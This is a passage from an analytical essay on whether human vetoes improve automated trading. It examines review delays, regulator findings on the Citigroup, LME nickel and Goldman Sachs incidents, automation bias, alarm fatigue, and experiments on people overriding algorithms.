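Going from 80 to 85 requests an hour adds only 6% to the work but doubles the delay. At 90 or more, the queue keeps growing. If proposals lapse after five minutes, as in the earlier example of the $5 million sale, many good trades will expire before a busy reviewer gets to them.

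Delays would be worse in real markets than in the model, because trading programs tend to react to the same events. Suppose requests rise from 60 to 600 an hour, similar to the nearly tenfold rise in volume during the flash crash. After ten minutes, about 85 orders would be waiting, and a new one would take almost an hour to reach the front, at a time when a mistake could cost the most.

Adding a second reviewer to share a queue of 80 requests an hour cuts the average time from six minutes to about 50 seconds. A single reviewer who shortened each check from 40 seconds to 30 would reduce the average to 90 seconds, but might miss more errors. This pressure to hurry is a good reason to keep the workload well below the theoretical maximum.

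### What waiting costs

The price changes in the table can be up or down, so a fund waiting to sell may get a better price or a worse one. If its reason for selling has nothing to do with short-term price movements, the gains and losses roughly cancel out over many trades, and the delay makes results less predictable but not necessarily worse on average. In the model behind the table, the typical change grows with the square root of the waiting time, so waiting four times as long doubles it.

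Delay costs more when the program's price forecast is right. Suppose the program predicts that a share will rise steadily by 0.2% over the next half hour. A 12-minute wait uses up 40% of that gain, or $4,000 on a $5 million purchase. If trading costs are $6,000, the expected profit without the delay is $4,000, so the wait eliminates it. For a strategy whose signal lasts only a few seconds, having a person approve each order would make the trade pointless.

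Orders to cut a loss are also vulnerable to delay, because they are requested when prices are already moving. On 6 May 2010, the E-Mini lost about 3% in four minutes. A fund that waited that long to sell $5 million of contracts would have received about $150,000 less, many times the typical change in the table. The cost of a human check therefore depends on the market at the time, and an average from calm days will understate it.

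### Which form of veto fits which time scale?

When serious harm can develop within about ten seconds, only limits that people set before switching the program on can reliably prevent it. If an alert takes five seconds and a physical reaction takes one, a person has four seconds left for everything else, including deciding whether to step in.

When there are between about ten seconds and a few minutes to respond, a person can interrupt trading if they are already watching, can stop it with one action, and are allowed to do so before knowing the cause. If they must first find the fault or get a manager's consent, a few minutes may not be enough. Limits are still necessary in this range to keep the exposure tolerable while the person responds.

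Approving each order is practical when the trade can wait several minutes and the number of requests stays well below what the reviewers can handle. These boundaries are rough, and a firm should set its own based on its rate of trading and the response times it measures in drills. A single trade can fall on both sides of a boundary, as the carmaker purchase did with its one parent order and 400 child orders.

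Many investment decisions are slow enough for this kind of approval. A pension fund that rebalances its holdings every month loses little if someone spends the morning checking the list. Large trades often take hours too. The company whose algorithm sold 75,000 E-Mini contracts in 20 minutes during the flash crash had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of another large sale within the previous year. For that earlier sale, it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. Someone who looked away for a minute would have missed about 250 contracts on average, compared with 3,750 in the flash crash.

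Slower trading has its own risk, since the price can move a long way in five hours, but speed is not always an advantage. In *Speed Traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) had 746 students trade in laboratory markets, most of which also included simple trading programs. Fast programs acted about once a second and slow ones about once every five seconds. The fast programs outperformed humans only as buyers in balanced markets, where people and programs were on both sides. When all the programs were buyers or all were sellers, humans and slow programs generally did better than the fast programs. The students were trading for themselves, not approving a program's orders, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about vetoes. Still, it suggests that a firm should measure what a delay costs its own strategy before concluding that it has no time for a human check. A ten-minute review adds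 only about 3% to the length of a five-hour sale.

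## Does the person know enough to say no?

Time to stop a trade doesn't help someone who does not know that anything is wrong, or who thinks the decision is somebody else's. Regulators have published detailed findings on three cases in which people with some power over automated trading let a mistake through or made matters worse. A Citigroup trader approved an order thousands of times too large, overnight staff at the London Metal Exchange switched off its automatic price limits, and a Goldman Sachs employee kept lifting blocks that had stopped faulty orders. The cases show how a human check can fail but not how often, because regulators seldom write about mistakes that traders caught in time.

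### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to the firm, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares on the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The trader planned to sell them as a basket, which is a set of orders sent together, in this case to match a share index.

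The order screen had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader did check the value, in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price. That price came from an outside data feed, which was down that morning, so the software used −1 instead. The field therefore displayed the trader's own entry of 58 million units as −58,000,000, exactly what the trader expected to see for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen displayed the true total, but the trader did not check them.

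At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and reading every warning would have meant going through 40 screens. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of Britain's largest banks and investment firms, counts 65 hard blocks among the 711. The rest were soft blocks, most of which concerned single orders above $50 million or above 30% of the stock's usual daily volume. One soft block applied to the whole basket and should have shown its total value, but because the market data was missing, it showed only that the total could not be found.

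The pop-up let the trader cancel everything or override the soft warnings. The trader overrode the warnings without scrolling down. The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final confirmation then showed that 291 orders remained, with a correct total value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

A correctly entered $58 million basket would have been below both of the soft limits set in dollars, $50 million for a single order and $100 million for the basket. Warnings about size should therefore have surprised the trader. The FCA does not explain why the trader dismissed them, but a likely reason is that the trader had already checked the size and regarded the later screens as a formality. The trader looked in only one place, and the figure there was unreliable.

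An execution algorithm began selling the basket in small slices over the day. Further automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders, worth $163 billion, after they had started trading. The firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended, and lost $48 million. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close.

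### The people who were meant to be watching

Two other teams at Citigroup could have caught the error. The desk that monitored the firm's own trades had been one person short for a year. At 8:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, it handed its work to another desk because of staff leave. The covering desk mainly monitored clients' orders and did not ordinarily deal with suspended orders from the firm's own traders.

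In the six seconds after 8:56:40, the monitoring system produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The covering desk did not pass any of them on. When the market fell, clients rang to ask why, and the desk called the firm's trading desks and read newswires to find out, although the explanation was in the alerts it already had.

The second team looked for signs of disorderly markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the team's system had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, so the team could see only eight. It emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. When nobody replied, it followed up four hours later.

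The trader found the mistake without help from either team. At 9:07, the trader opened a separate risk system, expecting a position of about plus $1.1 billion from the client's trade. It showed minus $800 million, and the figure was falling fast. The trader went back to the order screen, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30, about 14 minutes after the selling began. The trader took more than ten of those minutes to notice the problem but only three and a half to diagnose it, decide what to do and cancel the order. The trader could therefore act quickly once a figure from another source revealed the mistake.

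### The London Metal Exchange, 8 March 2022

The overnight staff at the London Metal Exchange (LME) had accurate prices but did not know what those prices meant for the exchange.

The LME is the world's largest market for futures on industrial metals. It used price collars, which it called price bands, to control sudden price moves. One band limited the price difference between consecutive trades, and a wider one limited how far the price could move over a longer period. Staff could adjust or suspend the bands. From 1:00 to 7:30 a.m. London time, a team of two in Hong Kong usually did this.

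On Monday 7 March 2022, soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the price of nickel rose from about $30,000 a tonne to $50,300. Brokers whose clients had bet on a lower price had to provide more cash as security, and several paid late. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to the exchange, senior managers discussed whether to suspend nickel trading and decided to wait. By the evening they knew that a further rise could cause several brokers to default the next morning. The managers told the FCA they would review the situation between 8 and 9 a.m.

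Nobody told the Hong Kong team about any of this. The evening handover email explained that London staff had suspended the price bands several times that day to let orders through, and that the same could happen again. It included no request to call if nickel kept rising. Senior managers were available by phone overnight, but the exchange had given only limited guidance on when to call them, because management wanted experienced staff to use their judgment.

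The team had already shown some judgment. During the Monday morning handover, it asked London whether suspending the bands would be reasonable, adding that it hesitated because some prices might be errors. London replied that suspending them would be fine. At 3:38 a.m. on Tuesday, the team emailed London to suggest a wider setting so that it could avoid suspending the bands, but nobody was reading those emails at night.

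Meanwhile, the system kept sending alerts about rejected orders, and traders called and wrote to complain. The exchange had trained the team to look for technical faults and mistaken orders. The team had never learned to treat an extreme price as a problem in itself, and saw its job as letting people trade at whatever price the market set. At 4:49 a.m., with nickel at $60,000, the team suspended the price bands.

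Over the next 79 minutes, the price rose to $101,365. The wider band had limited moves to $6,000 an hour, and the narrower one had kept the gap between trades to $540. With both off, the price once jumped $5,300 between two trades eight seconds apart. The suspension let the price climb much faster, but it did not start the rise, which the FCA attributes largely to big positions that traders held outside the exchange.

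Only senior managers could halt the market, and all of them were off duty. A board member woke at about 5:30 and saw the prices on his phone. Managers began discussing a halt at 6:07, agreed on it at a meeting that started at 7:30, and stopped nickel trading at 8:15. They also cancelled that day's trades, which led to litigation. The managers in London knew about the danger to the brokers, but learned only the next day that the price bands had been off. Staff in Hong Kong had known about the bands but were unaware of the danger to the brokers.

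The team's powers were also lopsided. It could remove the automatic limit on prices, but it could not replace it with a halt.

### Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013

At Goldman Sachs, an employee could stop faulty orders by leaving an automatic block in place. The bank had just introduced software to match its own potential options trades with clients' orders. The potential trades should have stayed inside the bank until they were matched, but a configuration error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in under an hour (SEC, 2015).

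Goldman had automatic blocks that stopped outgoing messages when too many were sent in a given period. The blocks came on, and the employee lifted several of them. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a lawyer's summary of the case, notes that staff lifted blocks repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. Goldman had already stopped creating the orders and begun to cancel them before the open, so some people at the bank knew about the fault while others were still lifting blocks. About 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes. Goldman lost $38 million, and could have lost $500 million if the exchanges had not cancelled or repriced many of the trades.

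The employee worked in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems. He believed he had the authority to lift the blocks, and no one objected, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). But the options traders had not authorised the removal, and nobody had told Mission Control that the bank had switched to a new system the day before, as ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) explains. The SEC concluded that Goldman had not properly circulated its policies on the blocks and that the responsible staff did not fully understand them.

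A high number of messages triggered the blocks, and that can have an innocent cause, such as a busy morning. Someone who had not heard about the switch to new software had little reason to suspect a fault. To refuse, the employee needed to know about the switch, see that thousands of different options all had a price of $1, and understand that the decision was not his to make. He could not infer any of this from his colleagues' silence, since they may not have been paying attention.

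### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too readily and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The Citigroup trader's first check resembles an error of commission, since the trader accepted a wrong figure and ignored the correct ones nearby. The team whose system had filtered out most of the alerts made something closer to an error of omission.

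Experience does not seem to prevent people from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023 in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms using suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at all levels of experience became significantly less accurate.

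The effort of disagreeing matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they viewed AI more favourably. Citigroup's pop-up had a similar imbalance, since overriding the warnings took one click but reading them meant going through 40 screens.

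Other results show less over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants first identified something themselves, then received advice and could change their answer. One group switched to a wrong answer on an AI system's advice in 9.0% of cases, and the other did so in 3.9%. These rates may be low partly because everyone had to commit to an answer first, which reduces over-reliance according to *Trusting the Tool*. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice.

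A trading desk could copy this step by having the trader write down the expected value of an order before the screen displays one. This would not have helped at the Citigroup trader's first check, when the expected and displayed figures agreed. But at the final confirmation, the trader would have had to compare $58 million with $196 billion.

Time pressure can make automation bias worse, according to Cummings (2017), whose work on aviation the EDPS cites. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task. It also notes that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task to do, perhaps because the system's output is hard to verify. None of these experiments involved traders, but if verification is the main difficulty, more time will help a trader only if they have something independent to check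 the order against.

### Why most alarms are false

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alarms after too many have needed no action. It can develop even when the alarms are very accurate, because errors are so rare that false alarms can still outnumber real ones.

Suppose that 1 order in 10,000 is wrong, and that an alarm catches 99% of the wrong orders but also goes off for 1% of the good ones. In a million orders, 100 are wrong, and the alarm catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 orders are fine, but 1% of them, or 9,999, also set off the alarm. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

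99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real, even though the alarm classifies 99% of orders correctly. People who find this surprising have usually overlooked the base rate, which is how common errors are. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security research, credits Axelsson with showing that the same problem affects intrusion detection systems. In one large security operation, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

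A desk that sends 2,000 orders a day would get about 20 alarms daily, of which about one a week would be real. A trader who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time. Checking them all is tedious for the trader, and most of the benefit goes to the firm. If each check takes 40 seconds, the desk spends about 68 minutes on checks for every error it catches, which is still worthwhile for the firm if the error would have cost even a few thousand dollars.

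Making the alarm more sensitive would hardly change these proportions. Even if it caught all 100 errors, 99% of the alarms would still be false. Reducing false alarms makes much more difference:

| Good orders that set off the alarm | False alarms per million orders | Real alarms per million orders | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
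| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

The table applies only if the firm can cut false alarms without missing more errors. The simplest way to cut them is to raise the threshold for a warning, but that also lets more small errors through.

People who handle alarms in other fields face similar odds. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) quotes figures from the security company Vectra AI. Security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67% of them, and reported that 83% were false. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms were invalid. The paper also describes it as rational for analysts to ignore certain types of alert when they know of a harmless local cause.

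*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety warnings. These figures do not measure how many overrides were mistakes. If nearly all the warnings were false, a high override rate might mean only that the clinicians were competent.

All 711 warnings at Citigroup came from an order that really was far too large, so false alarms do not fully explain what happened. The problem was repetition. People can hold only about four items in working memory, and a list of hundreds of separate breaches makes it hard to see the one fact that matters. But if the trader was used to pop-ups that needed no action, that would help explain the quick override. Neither regulator reports how often the desk's traders saw such warnings.

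Staff at the LME and Goldman could switch off the control that produced an alarm, as well as ignore the alarm itself. The Hong Kong team later told the FCA about "massive alerts" and complaints from traders, and suspending the bands dealt with both. Most of those alerts were for orders that traders meant to place, so the team considered them false alarms, but the managers in London needed to know that so many orders were above the band.

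### Four mistaken assumptions about the person

The EDPS paper lists assumptions that organisations wrongly make about the people who oversee automated decisions. It deals mainly with decisions about individuals, such as welfare payments and medical treatment, but four of the assumptions apply directly to these cases: that automation does not influence the person's judgment, and that the person has the authority to decide, knows what to do, and has suitable means of overriding the system.

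| Assumption | Citigroup's trader | The LME's overnight team | Goldman's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment is unaffected | False: trusted a wrong figure on the screen | Largely true: doubted some of the prices | Unclear: overruled the automatic block |
| Has authority | True: could cancel the order | Partly true: could suspend the bands but not halt the market | False: needed the options traders' authorisation |
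| Knows what to do | True, once the error was visible | False: trained only for technical faults and mistaken orders | False: did not fully understand the policy |
| Has the means | Partly true: cancelling took several attempts | Partly true: could not suspend one band without the other | True: could have left the blocks on |

Each person or team met at least one of the four conditions, but none met all of them. A firm that checked only whether the Citigroup trader had a cancel button and permission to use it would have approved the arrangement.

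The EDPS also doubts that overseers will always have suitable intentions, meaning a commitment to reducing risk. An overseer can lack that commitment without acting in bad faith. The EDPS describes experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, only some of whom received an AI system's recommendations. Those who did were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and the professionals tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The Hong Kong team also did what it thought the exchange wanted and kept trading open.

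A more basic objection comes from Bainbridge (1983), whom the EDPS quotes at length. Firms automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge concluded that the person can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. That judgement can still be useful in trading. Nobody could verify every slice of an algorithm's order, but almost anyone on a trading desk would know that $196 billion is too much to sell in a morning, if they took in the number.

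### Would better screens, training and staffing have been enough?

A defender of human checks could reply that these firms merely ran them badly, and that better screens, training and staffing would have prevented all three failures. The regulators' findings partly support this reply, since most of the faults they describe were fixable.

The case for a better screen at Citigroup is strong. The FCA points out that good pop-ups lead traders to pause and reflect before placing an order, and one line giving the basket's total value would have been far more useful than 711 lines about its parts. But the trader accepted a final confirmation that did display the total, so making the trader retype the amount, as ESMA recommends for soft blocks, would probably have worked better than displaying it more prominently.

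Adding more explanation to a screen can make decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a machine learning system. The clinicians chose less accurately when the system gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

Better staffing would have reduced Citigroup's losses but probably not prevented them. The firm sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average. If an experienced monitor had read the first alerts and stopped the order within two minutes, the firm would still have sold roughly $200 million, more than three times the intended amount. Training seems least relevant, since the trader made a slip and recognised it at once when the evidence was clear.

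The most reliable remedy was a hard block on the total value of a basket, which works without a person. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA found that the same control in London would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup added one after the incident, set at $4 billion, but a $58 million sale that somebody entered as $3.9 billion would still pass it.

Training and a proper briefing would have helped the LME team much more than a better screen, which would have changed little because the team could already see the price. At 4:42 a.m., the team reported that nickel was up almost 25% on the previous day's closing price. Later that morning, a board member proposed halting trading if the price was still up by 20% or more at 7:30. By that standard, there was already a case for a halt before the team suspended the bands, and the team could have made that case by telephone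 to someone with the power to act.

But the managers might have said no. On the Monday, with the price up by about 60%, they had decided that the market was not yet disorderly, and the committee they consulted had expected the price to fall. On the Tuesday, they took about two hours from their first discussion to halt trading. If they had taken as long after a call at 4:49, trading would have stopped at about 7:00, almost an hour after nickel passed $101,000. So the team also needed either to leave the bands on while the managers decided or to have its own power to pause the market. An extra person on the night shift with the same training and powers would have made little difference.

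Goldman's failure is the one training would most plausibly have prevented. If the employee had known that lifting a block required the options traders' consent, he would have had to ask them, and they might have mentioned the new system. Useful training would need to cover what a malfunction looks like as well as who is in charge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and the EDPS cites research in which seeing such failures during training reduced automation bias. The bank also needed to tell Mission Control about software changes, which is a matter of procedure rather than skill.

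Even so, tighter automatic price checks could have stopped many of the orders without relying on the employee. The SEC found that Goldman's checks were unreasonably wide before the market opened. Limits like those the bank used during normal trading hours would have stopped thousands of the $1 orders.

The reply also assumes that firms will make these improvements before something goes badly wrong. Citigroup had a warning in May 2018, when the desk that later provided cover did not notice an alert about a rejected sell order until after a closing auction, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that Citigroup's monitoring system did not rank alerts by size, and the firm recognised that it should. Four years later, the same desk failed to act on 284 alerts about very large orders. LME staff wrote in an October 2021 incident report that suspending the price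 bands left the market exposed to mistaken orders. The exchange planned some improvements as part of a new trading platform, with no certain date, and its staff were still suspending the bands the following March.

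## Do people improve results when they overrule trading algorithms?

A veto improves a firm's results only if it saves more on bad trades than it costs on good ones. Its average value per trade is:

value = p·h·L − (1−p)·f·G − c

Here p is the share of trades that are bad, h is the share of bad trades that the person stops, and L is the loss the firm avoids by stopping one. f is the share of good trades that the person wrongly stops, G is the profit the firm misses when that happens, and c is the cost of reviewing a trade, including the delay.

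Suppose 2% of a desk's trades are bad, and stopping one saves $50,000. The reviewer also wrongly stops 5% of the good trades, each of which would have earned $2,000, and every review costs $40. A reviewer who catches 60% of the bad trades saves $600 per trade reviewed. Subtracting $98 in missed profits and $40 in review costs leaves a gain of $462 per trade. If the reviewer catches only 10%, the saving falls to $100 and the veto loses $38 per trade. The veto breaks even when the reviewer catches about 14% of the bad trades.

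A reviewer who catches 60% of the bad trades adds nothing if they also stop 29% of the good ones. Delay can cost even more. In the earlier example of a short-term price forecast, a 12-minute wait cost $4,000, four times what a perfect reviewer could save with this veto.

The value of a veto is hard to measure when bad trades are rare. If 1 trade in 10,000 is bad and the reviewer catches 60% of bad trades, the veto pays for itself only if the average bad trade would lose more than about $2.3 million. A desk that reviews 20 trades a day would see a bad trade about every two years, so a worthwhile veto could look like a waste of money after a few years without one.

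### Malfunctions and investment judgements

A person may stop a program because it is malfunctioning, or because it is working as designed but seems to be making a bad investment. How sure the person needs to be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Stopping is the better choice when:

chance that the trade is bad × L > chance that it is good × G

In the earlier Knight Capital illustration, where L was ten times G, the threshold probability was about 9%. With an ordinary investment, the loss on a bad purchase is often similar to the profit on a good one, so the threshold is near 50%. A vague suspicion can therefore justify stopping a possible malfunction, but it usually cannot justify overruling the model on an ordinary investment.

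It is easier to tell whether a person was right to stop a mistaken order than whether they were right to overrule an investment judgement. Citigroup's trader knew the order was a mistake as soon as they saw the true position. But investment results depend partly on luck, so a person may overrule a model for years without learning whether doing so helps. Most experiments on overriding algorithms concern investment judgements.

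### Overriding an algorithm that trades well

Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) tested overrides directly in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*. Over three weeks, 409 people, mostly students at the University of Pisa, traded three fictitious stocks up to three times a day. Each stock was in either a good state, with a 70% chance of rising, or a bad state, with a 30% chance. A stock had an 80% chance of staying in the same state from one round to the next, so the best strategy was usually to keep stocks that had just risen and sell those that had just fallen. Investors tend to do the opposite, which economists call the disposition effect.

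For one week, an algorithm made the decisions in every second round. Some participants had an algorithm that followed the best strategy, and others had one that never traded. Only some people in each group could override it. The researchers scored each person's decisions from −1, for always doing the opposite of the best strategy, to +1, for always following it. These are the results for the first week:

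| Who made the decisions | Average score | Algorithm's decisions overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.02 | – |
| Algorithm that never traded, no override | 0.13 | – |
| Algorithm that never traded, with override | 0.17 | 12.0% |
| Algorithm with the best strategy, no override | 0.55 | – |
| Algorithm with the best strategy, with override | 0.32 | 21.9% |

When people could override the good algorithm, they lost about 44% of the improvement it offered over trading on their own. An ideal trader would never have overridden it, but would often have overridden the algorithm that never traded. People instead overrode the good algorithm almost twice as often as the one that never traded. One reason may be that the good algorithm traded more than people wanted to.

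Experience could not have corrected them quickly, because prices were so noisy that even the best strategy was right only 54.8% of the time. Someone who reversed one of its decisions would have seemed right about 45% of the time.

The override made people more willing to use an algorithm. In the third week, participants could choose whether to use one. Among those who had tried the good algorithm, 43.4% kept it if they could override it and 39.6% if they could not. Only 36.7% of all participants chose to use an algorithm, an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm even when it performs better than a person.

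This small increase did not make up for the worse decisions. If people who kept the good algorithm scored as they did in the first week, and everyone else scored 0.02, the average would be about 0.23 without an override and 0.15 with one. The version with an override would do equally well only if about 70% of people kept it. An earlier version of the study, *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors* (2021), reported that people also earned more in the week with an algorithm, and that the worst performers were the least likely to adopt one.

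The experiment put human judgement at a disadvantage because participants had no information that the good algorithm lacked, so overriding it could help only by luck. A fund manager may have better information than the participants did, but may also be less certain that the model is good.

### Robots with and without a stop button

*Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which traders had more freedom. The 137 participants, recruited at two Australian universities, traded a single stock, usually in groups of eight. Each session had 15 trading periods. The stock paid an average dividend of 50 cents at the end of each period and became worthless after the last one. Its expected value was therefore $7.50 at the start and fell by 50 cents a period. Participants could all work out this value, but people in such experiments often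 pay far more than the stock is worth, creating a bubble.

In 13 sessions, participants could launch simple trading robots while also trading manually. They chose a price, and the robot either posted offers at that price or waited for somebody else to make a suitable offer. The other four sessions were entirely manual. The researchers expected robots to improve prices because choosing a robot requires a trader to plan ahead, and they expected the effect to be strongest when traders had to commit to their choice.

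| Type of session | Number of sessions | Average gap between price and value |
|---|---|---|
| Manual trading only | 4 | $1.79 |
| Optional robots with a stop button | 7 | $1.72 |
| Optional robots that ran until the period ended | 3 | $2.09 |
| Compulsory robots that ran until the period ended | 3 | $1.61 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and bubbles formed in all four types of session. In the sessions with compulsory robots, traders paid a penalty if they did not launch one in time.

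Robots made the early periods less orderly. Until about period 10, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was wider in sessions with robots than in manual ones. Sudden crashes and surges were frequent in the first period, when traders were still guessing what others would do. In one session, traders launched 35 robots in that period and quickly stopped most of them. After the researchers adjusted for differences between periods, however, only the sessions with compulsory robots had significantly more crashes and surges than the manual ones.

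Manual orders may have had a calming effect, since the odds that a trade was part of a crash were about 65% lower if it involved a manual order. But small manual orders that completed a trade were linked to more surges.

There is only limited evidence that people who combined robots with manual trading earned more. No measure of robot use was correlated with earnings on its own, and the pattern appeared only in a regression that accounted for other aspects of each person's trading. In that regression, launching more robots was associated with higher earnings, but leaving a larger share of orders to robots was associated with lower earnings. Asparouhova and colleagues suggest that people who knew when to use a robot may also have been better at manual trading, in which case skill would explain both how they combined the two and why they earned more.

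The comparison between robots with and without a stop button comes closest to testing a veto. Traders who had the button stopped an average of 9.4 of the 11.2 robots launched per period. Prices were not measurably better as a result, although three sessions of each kind without a button are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The experiment could not test whether a stop button makes traders richer as a group, because their total earnings depended only on the dividends. No one reviewed a robot's orders before it sent them, so the results apply to interrupting a robot, not to approving its orders in advance.

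*For Better or For Worse* (Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues, 2022) describes a related experiment in which traders could not stop their robots, and the robots did much better. Each robot calculated what the stock was worth to its trader and made only trades that left that trader better off. Participants using these robots achieved 84% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 55% when everyone traded manually. The weakest third of manual traders benefited most, going from 5% to 74%. If a robot cannot make a bad trade, p in the formula is zero and a veto can only cost money, but few real algorithms come with that guarantee.

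### When the New York trading floor closed

Evidence from a real market is more favourable to human judgement. On 23 March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor because of COVID-19 and continued with electronic trading alone. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared the affected shares with similar shares that the closure did not affect. Without the floor, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, and prices contained larger errors.

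The pricing errors grew by 2–6%, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works. The proportional gap between buying and selling prices rose by 11%, as Rearick reports in *Human Stock Traders Still Have an Edge Over Robots at the NYSE*. This cost is small for each trade but adds up across a whole exchange. If the gap on a $50 share is two cents, an 11% increase costs a fund about $110 when it sells 100,000 shares.

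Roesch gives two reasons why the floor helps. People there pass on information in ways that electronic trading cannot, and clients can give their brokers some latitude in how to carry out an order. In both cases, people do part of the trading themselves. A risk officer watching an algorithm through a dashboard doesn't have those conversations or that latitude. The study therefore shows that people can add something to electronic markets, but not that they do so by vetoing trades.

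### The case against overriding a model

Many quantitative managers, who invest according to mathematical models, think people should rarely interfere. One of them, E. P. Chan, remarked that overriding a model is seldom a good idea, however treacherous the market looks (cited by Asparouhova and colleagues). *The Circle of Investment* (2016) gives two reasons: every intervention has a cost, and emotion can make bad results worse.

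The bad runs that most make people want to step in can also be due to chance. A strategy that is right 55% of the time has about a 25% chance of being wrong more often than right in any 20 trades. A manager who suspends it after every such run will keep interrupting a sound strategy. The manager also has to decide when to restart it, and may miss the recovery.

Comparisons between funds partly support this view. LeCompte's *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?* summarises a 2016 study of 9,137 hedge funds. The study measured alpha, the return left after allowing for the risks a fund takes. Among funds that bet on broad economic trends, those that followed systematic rules earned alpha of 4.9% a year after fees, against 1.6% for those that relied on managers' discretion. Among funds that invest in shares, the figures were almost equal, at 1.1% for systematic funds and 1.2% for discretionary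 ones.

Researchers at Stanford and Boston College had an AI system adjust the portfolios of mutual funds using only public information. According to Stanford's business school, the funds' managers generated $2.8 million of alpha per quarter between 1990 and 2020, while the adjusted portfolios generated $17.1 million. The study reconstructed past markets, and the AI system did not have to trade in them.

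Recent returns show that comparisons between discretionary and systematic funds are unstable. By early July 2026, funds run by stockpickers were up 15.5% for the year and systematic funds were up 10.8%, according to CNA's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (2026). Later that month, several large quantitative funds made money while many of their human-run competitors lost money (News Anyway, 2026). The two kinds of fund also differ in far more than whether somebody overrides the model, and none of these figures compares the same model with and without overrides.

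### When the model lacks information

The best argument for letting people overrule algorithms is that a person sometimes has relevant information that the model lacks. In early 2024, Chinese quantitative funds did badly when the small-company shares that many of them held fell sharply. Government-led funds then bought shares to support the market, and regulators restricted some kinds of selling. Models trained on past prices could not adapt. Bloomberg's *Quant Models Went Haywire As Chinese Stocks Crashed And Rallied* reported that leading funds trailed the share index they were trying to beat by an average of 12 percentage points in two weeks.

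A manager who followed the news could have known that the rules had changed before the models had enough data to reflect the change. But recognising that a model has become unreliable is much easier than knowing what to buy instead. Lo and Mueller draw a similar distinction in *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010), arguing that a manager can believe a model within certain limits and doubt it outside them. When the market moves beyond those limits, the manager can study the model's behaviour in more conditions, or admit ignorance and limit the damage the model could do.

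A manager who wants to limit losses might halve a position. If the manager is wrong, the fund still makes half the profit, so this decision requires much less evidence than replacing the model's forecast with the manager's own.

Managers may have private insight less often than they think. In a Harvard study, an AI model predicted the direction of 71% of active fund managers' trades. Cohen, one of the researchers, concluded that human judgement was more systematic than it appeared (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). However, the 29% of trades it failed to predict were more closely associated with outperformance (investingLive, 2026). This fits the view that discretion is valuable in a minority of decisions, although it does not prove that unusual decisions caused the better results. A manager would still need to recognise those decisions before making them.

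### Supervising AI agents that trade

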